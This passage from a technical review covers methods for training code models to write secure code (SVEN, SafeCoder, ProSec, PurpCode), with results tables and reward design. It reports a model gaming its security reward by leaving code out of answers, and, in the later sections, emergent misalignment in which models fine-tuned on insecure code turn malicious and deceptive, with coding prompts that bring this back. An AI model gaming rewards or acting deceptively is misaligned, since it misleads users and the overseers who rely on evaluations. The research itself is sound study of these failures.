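| CodeGen-2.7B, SVEN | 59.1% → 92.3% | 14.0% → 11.7% |
| StarCoder-3B, SafeCoder | 68.3% → 93.0% | 30.7% → 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder | 66.6% → 91.2% | 36.8% → 35.9% |
| Mistral-7B, SafeCoder | 63.1% → 89.6% | 35.2% → 33.7% |

For SafeCoder, the first figure in each cell comes from the same model after instruction tuning without the security pairs. All six models in that study became much more secure but lost between 0.9 and 2.7 points on HumanEval. The loss with SVEN nearly disappeared when the model had 100 attempts at each problem (41.6% without SVEN, 41.0% with it).

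The flawed code in each pair contributed to the gain. When He, Vero and colleagues trained only on the fixes, security fell by 5 points in one model and 12 in another. Applying the losses to whole programs instead of the changed tokens lowered security by 11 to 12 points.

SVEN also helped with path traversal. When prompted to write code that reads a file named by a visitor, the original model often passed the name to `os.path.join`, Python's counterpart of the function in the 2010 file server. With the secure prefix, it almost always used `safe_join`, which refuses paths outside a given folder. In a version of the database test that Pearce and colleagues had used on Copilot, every program SVEN wrote was secure, even when it followed a vulnerable database function. But SQL injection accounted for a quarter of SVEN's training programs, more than any other weakness.

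Both studies used CodeQL to check security and discarded programs that did not compile or parse. They did not test whether the remaining programs did what the prompt asked. HumanEval measures correctness only on other tasks, so some of the 92% may be harmless code that doesn't work.

### Preferences learned from the model's own mistakes

Good pairs of flawed and fixed code are rare in public repositories. He and Vechev checked theirs by hand after finding mislabeled commits. One was listed as a path traversal fix because its message contained the words "path" and "fix", but it only changed a directory name. An unchecked collection 19 times larger gave worse results. He, Vero and colleagues automated the search with keywords and CodeQL, but 145 million commits yielded only 465 usable pairs.

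In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) had the model produce the pairs itself. A general-purpose model wrote coding tasks likely to lead to a particular weakness, and the model in training attempted them. When an analyser found a flaw, the researchers told the model what was wrong and asked for a repair. The model could often repair a flaw it had just written, much as Sun and colleagues' agents could recognise their own flaws. If the analyser accepted the repair, the flawed and repaired versions became a pair.

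ProSec then uses preference tuning, which trains a model to rank one answer above another. With the average log probability per token as a program's score, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (score of preferred program − score of rejected program) − γ)

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how much the difference counts, and γ is the margin by which the preferred program should outscore the other.

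Training with ProSec cut the vulnerable share of CodeLlama-7B's programs from 52.0% to 26.0%, and that of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini from 50.6% to 33.5%. Training the same models on SafeCoder's pairs instead brought the shares to 40.3% and 44.7%. ProSec also slightly improved both models' average scores on ordinary programming tests. As described, the study used the same analyser to choose the training pairs and to judge the results, so flaws it can't detect would have gone unnoticed at both stages.

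Security training can also teach a model to use a safety measure where it doesn't belong, such as cleaning text for a web page when the program only prints it on a screen. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues added training pairs in which the ordinary program is preferred to the "secure" one on an ordinary task. The model trained with only a tenth of these pairs would have ranked best on security alone, with about 6% of its code vulnerable, but it scored 15% on ordinary programming, compared with 45% for the model trained with seven tenths.

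### Rewards for secure code

Reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same way. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if Amazon's code analyser found no problem in its answer and 0 otherwise. The model learned to leave code out of its answers, because an answer with no code always counted as secure. The researchers then reserved the full reward for secure code and gave 0.8 for a refusal, because some training requests were malicious and should be refused.

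Before its reinforcement stage, PurpCode teaches the model security rules through worked examples. The example for a request to load a YAML file includes an explanation of the weakness and a recommendation to use Python's safe loading function. In the reinforcement stage, the model writes several answers to each request, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer has the flaw, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that request. If 95% of answers had the flaw, as with path traversal in Akhoundali and colleagues' chatbot test, all eight answers in a group would be flawed two thirds of the time. Teaching the rules first makes it more likely that at least one answer is safe.

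Liu, Diwan and colleagues compared three methods on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

| Test | Before | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Working and secure code (CWEval, Python) | 48% | 20% | 56% | 52% |
| Harmless requests answered with secure code | 83.9% | 51.1% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

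PurpCode more than doubled the CodeLMSec score but hardly changed the share of programs that both worked and were secure, which rose from 48% to 52% on CWEval. The CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 tasks, so that rise may come from a single task. PurpCode's security requests and its requests with functional tests were separate sets, which might explain why the two skills didn't improve together.

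SafeCoder did far more damage here than in its original study. He, Vero and colleagues designed it for instruction tuning and warned that it did not cover models that were already instruction-tuned, as this one was.

Two studies combine function and security in one reward. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) adds a score for running correctly to a score for security. Its small evaluation can't show a security gain because the analyser found no flaws in the evaluated code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a trained model to detect vulnerabilities. Instead of running functional tests, it compares each program's length and structure with what the code-writing model produced before the training, and it gives very short or empty programs a negative reward. The comparison could discourage fixes that require reorganising the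 code.

The reinforcement learning formula given earlier shows how much the choice of reward matters. Take the same starting point, where 28% of programs work and are safe, 12% work but are unsafe, and 60% don't work, with β = 0.2:

| Programs that earn the reward | Works and is safe | Works but is unsafe | Does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program without a vulnerability | 31.8% | 0.1% | 68.1% |
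| Programs that work and withstand an attack | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| The same, if the attack misses a fifth of unsafe programs | 90.7% | 8.0% | 1.3% |

The first row is based on the assumption that nonworking programs have no vulnerabilities. In the last row, nearly all the remaining unsafe programs have flaws that the attack can't detect. PurpCode and the two 2026 systems assess security by examining the code rather than attacking the running program.

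### Weaknesses outside the training data

He and Vechev tested SVEN on weakness types that were missing from its training pairs, and He, Vero and colleagues did the same for SafeCoder. The table compares the percentage-point gains in secure programs.

| Method and model | Gain on trained types | Untrained types, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B (4 untrained types) | 33.2 | 53.4% → 77.1% |
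| SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B (13 other types) | 33.2 | 49.1% → 57.3% |
| SafeCoder, StarCoder-1B | 29.2 | 61.4% → 57.4% |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B | 24.6 | 49.3% → 50.4% |
| SafeCoder, Phi-2 | 21.0 | 63.3% → 62.8% |
| SafeCoder, Mistral-7B | 26.5 | 57.7% → 67.4% |

SVEN's large gain on four vulnerability types is encouraging, but one of them, CWE-119, is a general category of memory errors that includes two types from the training data. On the 13 other types, SVEN's gain was about a quarter of its usual size. SafeCoder's average gain fell from 25 points to less than 2, and only Mistral-7B clearly improved.

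These models therefore seem to have learned mostly repairs for particular flaws. This is plausible because the placeholder that prevents SQL injection has little in common with the check that prevents path traversal. Sun and colleagues' agents were similarly specific when they copied flaws from nearby code.

ProSec and PurpCode deal with this by training on more types of weakness. PurpCode's training requests come from 7,288 vulnerable programs with 90 kinds of weakness, including some programs that a model wrote to break rarely violated rules. The CWE catalogue has more than 900 entries, though many don't apply to Python. Security training in Python also improved PurpCode's output in other languages. But neither study's main results separate weaknesses covered in training from those that weren't. A better test would leave out one type at a time, retrain the model and attack the programs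 it writes.

### Insecure code and behaviour outside programming

Training on flawed code can also cause harm outside programming, as it did in Cloud and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to respond to requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

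Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. Neither group became misaligned, so the effect depended on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code and not just on the code itself.

The earlier example of careful and careless authors suggests why. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the assistant in its training examples is helpful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A helpful assistant supplies insecure code unasked 5% of the time, and a malicious one 90% of the time. After two insecure answers, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to 77%. If the user had asked for insecure code to show a class, both kinds would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

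Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed and tested a similar explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure example during training and left it out afterwards. The model showed far less misalignment than one trained without the instruction. Telling the model that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that such descriptions make the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

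The method Tan and colleagues used is close to conditional training in reverse. They described the bad behaviour during training and then removed the description. In conditional training, Korbak and colleagues labelled both good and bad lines, then asked for the good label at generation.

These results are little evidence of how ordinary corpora affect models, and they don't show that accidental bugs on GitHub make models malicious. The fine-tuning sets consisted largely or entirely of insecure answers from an assistant, whereas a public corpus mixes flawed and sound code from many authors.

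### What an explanation leaves unchanged

The explanation removed most of the misalignment, but Tan and colleagues' models and those trained with the educational purpose all kept writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues' models did so even without the instruction, perhaps because it had described malice rather than programming errors.

The instruction "You write insecure code" also brought back some of the misalignment in Tan and colleagues' models, and a prompt about a cybersecurity class did the same in the educational ones. Misalignment can return even after further training on good examples. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but a coding-related instruction brought them back on two of the eight questions.

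The wording of a description also matters. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often failed to make the original model show the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. The paper cites earlier evidence that instructions which do produce the behaviour tend to protect better during training.

A developer who keeps flawed code in a corpus therefore has good reason to state what is wrong with it, but the explanation alone may not stop the model from reproducing the flaw. SVEN and SafeCoder reduced flawed output by also giving the model the fixed version and training it to prefer that version. Testing such a model only on ordinary requests could miss the flaw, which could return when a prompt or a nearby file resembles the examples marked as bad.
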